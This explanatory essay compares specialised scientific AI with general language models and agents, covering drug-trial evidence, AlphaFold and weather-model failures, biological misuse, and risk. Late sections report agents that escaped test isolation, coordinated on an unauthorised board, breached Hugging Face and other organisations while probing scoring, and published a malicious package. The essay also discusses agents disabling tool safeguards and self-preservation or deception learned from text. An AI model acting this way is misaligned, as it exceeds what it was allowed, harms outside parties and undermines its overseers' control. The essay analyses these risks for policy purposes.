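Other candidates have failed for reasons common in drug development. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment was safe but didn't relieve itching or inflammation. Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug after two patients died from the treatment. With AI's help, Generate:Biomedicines took an antibody against the Covid-19 virus from computer design to human trials in 17 months, but then paused its development as a way to prevent infection because demand had changed. BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* reports that Isomorphic Labs, Google's sister company, had raised at least $7.7 billion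 by November 2026 without starting a human trial.

AI-designed drugs seem to do unusually well in phase 1. ProMarket cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules, in which 80 to 90 per cent succeeded in phase 1, compared with about half of drugs historically. Only about 40 per cent succeeded in phase 2, which ProMarket describes as the industry's usual rate. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports an advantage for AI in phase 2, with success rates of 45 per cent for companies built around AI and 29 per cent for the industry. The two sources differ more on the industry's usual rate than on the rate for AI.

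The samples are also small. If 20 drugs each had a 40 per cent chance of success, between 5 and 11 of them (25 to 55 per cent) would succeed about nine times in ten. The phase 2 record therefore can't yet show whether AI picks drugs that are more likely to work.

### The steps that remain

Faster discovery has a limited effect on the total time. As an illustration, suppose that a drug programme takes 12 years and discovery takes 2 of them. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the programme would still take 10 years:

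2 / 12 = 1/6

The whole programme would be only one sixth shorter. Rentosertib's quick start saved about 1.5 to 2.5 years, so the time saved in the illustration is realistic.

Much of the remaining time goes on finding out what a drug does in people. Safety is one reason trials need so many patients. If a drug seriously damages the liver of one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among n treated patients is

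1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>

If a drug causes liver damage in 1 in 1,000 patients, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 10 per cent in a trial of 100 patients and 95 per cent in a trial of 3,000. A model might predict that liver damage is possible, but doctors would still need to know how often it happens.

Researchers also have to find the right dose, so rentosertib's trial compared three doses. They then have to recruit patients who have the disease, meet the trial's conditions and agree to take part. If 20 hospitals each found two such patients a month, recruiting 320 would take eight months. In rentosertib's phase 3 trial, each patient takes the treatment for 52 weeks, so follow-up adds at least a year.

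AI could still save a lot of time and money by predicting which trials will fail. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that the industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials and that regulators approve only around 12 per cent of candidates. A start-up called BioinvestGPT simulates trials with virtual patients. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its predictions for several trials before their results were known, and it has been right about five of the first six. Coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in nine, so the record is promising but not convincing.

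The possible gain is large. Suppose that 12 of 100 drug candidates would eventually win approval, and that a simulator correctly classified five-sixths of those 12 and five-sixths of the other 88. It would keep 10 of the 12 and about 15 of the 88. Companies could then get 10 approved drugs from about 25 trial programmes, compared with 12 from 100 if they tested every candidate. They would also lose two useful drugs without knowing which ones.

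### Would more intelligence help?

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, present an economic model that helps to separate these effects. They divide research into four stages and multiply the productivity of each:

ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here ω is the overall productivity of research, and α, β, γ and δ are productivity in generating questions, ideas, designs and tests. In their drug example, the question might come from noticing that no known molecule binds to a faulty protein. The idea is that a certain family of molecules might bind to it, the design is a particular molecule, and the test measures whether that molecule binds.

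Doubling any one of the four doubles the total, whereas the illustration of the 12-year programme showed a saving of only one sixth of the time. The results differ because the illustration assumes that the same drugs go through the same trials. The economic model counts successes, so better designs can help by making each test more likely to succeed. If a laboratory tests 50 molecules a year and AI raises the share that work from 2 to 4 per cent, it will find two a year instead of one without working any faster. But if AI only produces more designs of the same quality, a laboratory that is already at capacity will gain nothing.

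Agrawal and colleagues think AI has helped most with design so far, and give AlphaFold as the main example. They expect human judgement to remain indispensable in at least some of the stages for about ten years, but they assume this in their model rather than derive it.

Google DeepMind develops AI agents, but its essay *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a similar imbalance. It says these agents have made ideas plentiful and cheap to produce while testing remains slow and expensive, and that the gap is widening in most fields. It recommends that governments fund more laboratory capacity, including automated laboratories, though it accepts that these are expensive, still at an early stage and suitable only for some fields.

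The essay also gives an example of an agent choosing better tests. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two, and Google's Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of his drugs worked and two of Co-Scientist's did. If they had split the five drugs at random, Co-Scientist would have had a 3 in 10 chance of getting both that worked, so the result is only weak evidence that it chooses better than an expert.

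People draw opposite conclusions about general models from this. Some think a more general model would add little because the main limits are data, trials and incentives, as Javorsky argues. Hill takes a strong version of this view, telling Kellogg Insight that fully automating any single task would not meaningfully change the rate of drug discovery. That seems right for predicting structures, but it is probably too strong for predicting which drugs will fail in patients, since failed trials account for so much of the cost.

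On the other reading, AlphaFold's modest effect on medicine is a reason to want more general systems. Richardson suggests that AlphaFold had little effect on applied work partly because it covers only a small part of drug development, and that larger gains may need more flexible tools and automated laboratories. A general agent could help design a trial, search medical records for suitable patients, run laboratory equipment and prepare documents for regulators. This would address several of the limits on Amodei's list, though it wouldn't make a disease progress faster or persuade a company to develop an unprofitable drug.

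The existing evidence doesn't test this possibility well. KSL cites a McKinsey report which found that investment in AI for drug discovery has gone mainly into areas where the technology already works best, such as designing molecules, rather than into the long trials that hold the industry back. The trial results so far therefore show what happens when companies use AI mostly to find drugs, and are much weaker evidence of what would happen if companies also used it throughout the trials.

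Agents could save a meaningful amount of time without removing the waiting. If 3 of the 10 years after discovery were spent on paperwork, planning and finding patients, halving that time would save 1.5 years, almost as much as making discovery instantaneous. Much of this work is reading and writing documents, which suits a language model better than a model like AlphaFold. Existing language models may be able to do some of it, if hospitals give them access to the records and regulators accept the results.

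## How the risks differ

An agent with access to medical records and laboratory equipment could do kinds of harm that AlphaFold can't. But specialised models can also be dangerous. Some of them help to design proteins, which could be useful to terrorists as well as drug companies. Whether a system is specialised or general is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. The danger depends more on how the system fails outside its training data, what its output could help someone to do, how much it can do without approval, and whether it learned by imitating people.

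### Proteins without a fixed shape

AlphaFold was trained on structures that laboratories had managed to measure, which came mostly from proteins with a stable shape. It also returns a structure for disordered proteins, which do important work in the cell but have no single shape under normal conditions, either throughout or over long stretches. Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, put the disordered share of human proteins at 30 to 40 per cent.

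Gopalan and Narayanan ran AlphaFold 3 on 72 proteins that experiments had shown to be mostly disordered. They counted a confidence score above 70 as a prediction of a stable shape, and anything lower as a prediction of disorder. AlphaFold's predictions did not match the experiments for 32 per cent of the amino acids. About a third of these mismatches were in regions that can fold in some circumstances, for example when attached to another molecule, so AlphaFold may have predicted a real shape in the wrong setting. Gopalan and Narayanan call the rest, 22 per cent of all the amino acids, hallucinations.

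That figure overstates how often AlphaFold predicts a structure that doesn't exist, because it also counts low scores for regions that do have a stable shape. Those errors won't lead anyone to trust a false structure. The study is also small, and its proteins are unusually difficult. Even so, some of the errors were more serious, with AlphaFold giving high scores to shapes that don't exist.

The review *AlphaFold 3* suggests that AlphaFold 3 can produce false structures because it builds a structure by removing noise and can mistake real disorder for noise. According to the review, these false structures often have confidence scores well below 50, so a biologist who checks the scores would have reason to doubt them. But they lack the ribbon-like look that made AlphaFold 2's doubtful regions easy to spot, so a biologist who sees only the picture could be misled.

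AlphaFold 2 has a different weakness, which is that it sometimes predicts implausible shapes with confidence scores above 70. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) examines its predictions for the complete sets of proteins of many species and reports such scores for helices 100 to 300 amino acids long, often with sharp bends. The paper also cites a study in which changing just five amino acids could produce a drastically different structure with much the same confidence. For 49 well-studied organisms, 30 to 40 per cent of the amino acids have low confidence scores, but many of these are in disordered regions, and in one benchmark AlphaFold 2 detected disorder better than software designed for the purpose.

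Sarti and Cazals built a second check that doesn't rely on AlphaFold's own score. For each amino acid, it counts how many others lie within 10 ångströms, then compares the pattern with those of plausible and implausible structures. They report that it gives low scores to the false helices. They couldn't measure its overall accuracy, because nobody has a complete list of AlphaFold's mistakes.

### Storms stronger than any in the record

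Weather models can fail in a similar way when a storm is stronger than any they have seen. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by hiding strong storms from FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. They deleted every moment in the training data when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all the tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure had fallen below 970. (The lower the pressure, the stronger the storm.)

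Sun and colleagues trained a model without strong storms, and its forecasts of storm pressure barely went below 980 hPa. When they started it from a storm that was already strong, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Having less training data did not explain these failures, because another version that kept the strong storms but lost a random quarter of its data did about as well as one trained on everything.

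Nothing in the forecasts revealed the problem. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, every forecast from the model trained without strong storms kept the pressure above 980 hPa, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring. The model also did as well as the others on ordinary weather, so the usual tests would have missed the fault. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from only one ocean in the training data, the model did better, which suggests that a model can learn from similar storms elsewhere.

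In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that the European Centre's physics-based model forecast record-breaking weather better than GraphCast and other AI models. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

In October 2026 several groups replied that this was partly a result of how the models make forecasts. Suppose that a town's record is 40 °C, and that the weather ten days ahead has a 30 per cent chance of reaching 42 °C and a 70 per cent chance of reaching 37 °C. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average:

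0.3 × 42 + 0.7 × 37 = 38.5

This forecast never breaks the record. If researchers look only at the occasions when the town reached 42 °C, the model will seem 3.5 degrees too low, even if it predicts the chance of record heat perfectly. An ensemble can show that chance by putting three in ten of its forecasts at 42 °C.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with ENS, the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, on the records set over land in 2022. The AI ensembles did better on record heat and cold at almost every forecast range from two to ten days, partly because ENS predicted extreme heat records too often. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found the same for heat in every region and confirmed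 it with measurements from weather stations.

The ranking also depends on which mistakes matter most. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that the European Centre's single physics-based forecast predicts records much more often than AI models do. The physics-based forecast therefore looks better if the evaluation counts only records that occurred, and worse if false alarms count heavily. A town that can open cooling centres cheaply should worry more about missed heatwaves than false alarms, so it might prefer the physics-based forecast unless someone adjusts the AI model to predict records more often.

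The October results don't overturn the FourCastNet experiment. Record heat in one town may be ordinary a few hundred kilometres away, so a model's training data can include similar heat, whereas Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical storms from the training data worldwide. However, they tested only one older model. They conjecture that newer models share the fault because they are trained in much the same way.

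In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied 178 recent cyclones. The design behind WeatherNext 2 forecast the storm's position better than ENS for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and the spread of its forecasts didn't match the real uncertainty. The version that hurricane forecasters use was also trained on records of past storms, so its wind forecasts may be better.

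### Which confidence scores are usable

A confidence score is useful if it matches how often the system is right. Anyone can check a weather model's scores by counting how often it rained when the model gave an 80 per cent chance of rain. AlphaFold's developers made a similar check against newly measured structures and found that its scores were right on average. Both scores can mislead in the unusual cases described above, but they have a definite meaning, and researchers can find out where they fail.

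A language model also calculates probabilities, but for the next token, not for whether a statement is true. Suppose a chemist asks for a melting point, and the correct answer is 142 °C. The model might give "142" a low probability only because many writers would round it to 140. It might also give a high probability to every word in a reference to a nonexistent paper, because each word is typical of such references. The chemist can ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, but the reply is also generated text.

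Training on questions with known answers can make this worse. If a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing is then never worse than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer cost c points, guessing would pay only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining to answer scores zero, a model gains on average from answering only when it has more than a 75 per cent chance of being right. Developers can therefore train a model to decline when it is unsure, but this is easiest in subjects where they have many questions with known answers. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would instead report a probability for each statement, though nobody has yet built a full version.

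Invented facts do the most harm to people who can't recognise them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial in which chatbots often gave beginners incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes an expert might have noticed. Beginners who used chatbots ordered their first materials sooner than beginners who didn't, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

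Specialised models therefore give more useful confidence scores than language models, at least on problems similar to those in their training data. A language model's answer can still be more reliable than either kind of score if something else can check it, as Lean does for a proof.

### Biological models and misuse

Hong and colleagues tested whether chatbots could help beginners do dangerous biology. Specialised models raise a related problem, because the knowledge that helps a biologist treat a disease can also help someone cause one. For example, a model might predict which changes to a virus would let it escape the immune system. A vaccine developer could use the prediction to prepare for new variants, while someone else could use it to make a virus more dangerous. The model cannot distinguish between these uses because its input and output are the same in both cases.

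Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain assessed 57 leading AI tools for biology in 2025. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 of them "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning that each needs individual review. These ratings describe what the tools could help people do, not whether anyone has misused them. The other 29 tools received neither rating, so "biological AI" is too broad a label for deciding what to restrict.

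So far these tools mostly help experts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body founded by leading AI companies, explains why. A user has to choose the right tool, prepare the data in the right form, often write some code, and understand the output. Making what the tool designs also takes laboratory skills. A general model can explain many of these steps in ordinary language, so its main effect may be to let more people try.

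The two kinds of system affect different parts of the risk. In rough terms,

expected harm = N × a × s × h

where N is the number of people with the necessary skills, a is the share of them who would attempt an attack, s is their chance of success and h is the harm a successful attack would do. A chatbot that teaches beginners mainly raises N, and may raise s as well. A design tool in the hands of an expert mainly raises h. Doubling either N or h doubles the total, so one can't decide which is worse without estimating them.

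Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that the specialised tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need separate policies. The claim about risk is plausible if the severity of the worst possible attack matters more than the number of people able to carry out a smaller one. A law aimed only at general-purpose models would leave out some of the systems that most worry biosecurity experts.

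### The trial with beginners

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly students, with very little laboratory experience. They worked on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks, with no teaching except safety training and a short course on using chatbots. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

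The three tasks in the core sequence were to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. Four people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) completed all three. A difference of one person is no evidence that chatbots helped or hindered.

There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with chatbots did better on four of the five tasks, and 69 per cent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others. The chatbot group also reached that goal about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the real effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot,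 perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect on the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the chatbot group to finish it. At the rates they found, the trial would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. The tasks also left out much of what a real attacker would need to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

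The models dated from mid-2025, and developers have released several generations since. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Both findings are Anthropic's assessments of its own product. Since the reported uplift is for well-resourced actors rather than beginners, the division between chatbots for beginners and design tools for experts may already be breaking down.

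### Agents that reached outside their tests

In these examples a person decides to misuse the system. In July 2026, however, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and during the test they got onto the internet even though they were supposed to be cut off from it.

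The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI found on the 20th that its agents had probably been responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage. So for about a week after the attack, OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, says in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that the agents got into four outside organisations and took data from Hugging Face, but that the incident itself did no enormous harm.

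METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published the findings of its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying more to find out how the test's scoring worked than to steal the answers.

Tegmark describes such agents as having goals of their own, but METR's account suggests that they were pursuing a good result on a task from OpenAI, by means that OpenAI hadn't allowed. That is still dangerous, because people who assign a goal to an agent can't list every method they would object to.

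Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 had also published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems ran the package. Human error contributed to these breaches, but a system that is safe only when every test is set up perfectly will eventually cause harm.

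The risk also rises with the number of agents. If each of 1,200 independent runs had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unauthorised action, the chance of at least one would be 70 per cent. A developer who tested a dozen runs would probably see nothing wrong. The agents in the Hugging Face attack weren't independent. They exchanged messages, so one agent's discovery could spread to hundreds of others.

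A weather model has no comparable way to do harm. It only predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, so it can't send commands, and no software treats its output as instructions. Its training also rewards only accuracy, regardless of what happens after people read the forecast. It can still contribute to a disaster through error, if people rely on a bad forecast.

The difference in risk comes from autonomy and access more than from generality. If an engineer connected a weather model to software that opened the gates of a dam, the system could flood a town without anyone's approval. Driverless cars are also specialised, and they can kill people. But a general agent with access to a computer is harder to contain because it can do many more things, including some that its developers never thought to test.

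### What a model learns from human text

Human writing includes many people who lie to avoid trouble and many fictional machines that resist being switched off. A model trained to predict text learns how such stories continue. If an agent is put in a similar situation, for example by reading in its instructions that a newer model will replace it, a deceptive or self-protective response may be a likely continuation. This is one reason Bengio and his colleagues want to stop training AI systems to imitate people.

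Removing the imitation wouldn't entirely remove the problem. An agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so training that rewards finished tasks could also favour agents that avoid being switched off, even if they had never read a story about it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face may have been looking for the scoring system because their training had rewarded high scores. METR's findings fit that explanation at least as well as they fit imitation, though they don't prove it.

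Human text also contains a lot about what people value. Someone who asks a language model for a cheaper catalyst doesn't have to explain that the catalyst shouldn't poison the factory's workers, although Pushmeet Kohli found that agents still miss such assumptions. A system trained only by reward would learn none of these assumptions unless its developers wrote each one into the reward.

Because a language model learns from human writing, it can learn to refuse a harmful request. If a user describes a plan to hurt people, the plan is in the text and the model can respond to it. A protein-design model receives only a sequence or a target shape. Its developers can limit who uses it or leave dangerous data out of its training, but they can't teach it to recognise a bad purpose that never appears in its input. Not having learned from people makes deception less of a concern for such a model,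 but it also makes misuse harder to prevent.

Training models to imitate human writing also makes their behavior easier to inspect, because reasoning models usually work through a problem in ordinary language. The agents in the Hugging Face attack left tens of thousands of messages, and investigators would have had a much harder job if the agents had communicated in a code of their own. But *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* points out that the written reasoning may not be what produced an action. Training that rewards only results could make the text less informative over time, since the reward doesn't depend on whether the text is accurate or even readable.

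Which effect of imitation is larger probably depends on how autonomous the system is. A chatbot that has learned something about deception can mislead its reader, who may be able to check the answer. An agent could act on the same tendency for days before anyone checked. Readable reasoning is also more useful in an agent, but only if a person or other software reads it in time.

### When an agent uses specialised tools

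| Property | Harm | Systems that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable outside the training data | People act on a false structure, forecast or fact | All of them; protein and weather models usually give a score that people can check |
| Can design or improve biological molecules | Experts make something more dangerous than they could before | Biological design models, and increasingly agents that use them |
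| Explains technical work in ordinary language | Beginners get through steps that used to need training | Chatbots and research agents |
| Acts without approval and can reach outside systems | Break-ins and other actions that nobody authorised | Research agents; also specialised systems that control something, such as driverless cars |
| Learned by imitating people | Deception or self-preservation picked up from text | Chatbots and research agents, but not AlphaFold, WeatherNext or Evo 2 |

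A system like the Virtual Lab, in which a language model plans the work and protein tools make the predictions, can combine every row of the table. The language model works quickly and can operate many of the tools together, and they give it predictions that it couldn't make by itself.

This weakens the main barrier to using biological tools, which is the expertise they require. The Frontier Model Forum cites a RAND study from June 2026 in which language-model agents could already choose suitable tools and carry out the first steps of using them. The Forum is also concerned that agents might reconstruct a restricted tool from published papers, or restore abilities that developers had removed by filtering the training data. Hong's trial provides little evidence about any of this, because its participants used chatbots, not agents connected to specialised biological models.

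Using a specialized model could make an agent's errors more or less likely. An agent that runs ESMFold doesn't have to make up a protein structure, but it may pass on the result without its confidence score, or base later steps on a region with a low score. A biologist who sees only the final recommendation would have no reason to suspect either problem.

Developers can't rely on safeguards built into each tool. In another RAND study that the Forum cites, from July 2026, agents could ignore, bypass or disable them. The Forum recommends controls at several points, including limits on which tools an agent can call, records of what it does with them, and human review of the riskiest work. The Forum's members sell these agents, so they have an interest in solutions that keep them in use, but their advice is still sensible.

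The Forum also supports checks outside the AI system. Someone who wants to turn a design into a living thing usually has to order DNA, and the companies that make it can compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In recent tests, upgraded screening software detected some dangerous sequences even after AI had rewritten them or someone had split them into pieces. Screening has to keep improving as design tools do, but it works the same way whether the sequence came from an expert with a specialised model or a beginner with an agent.
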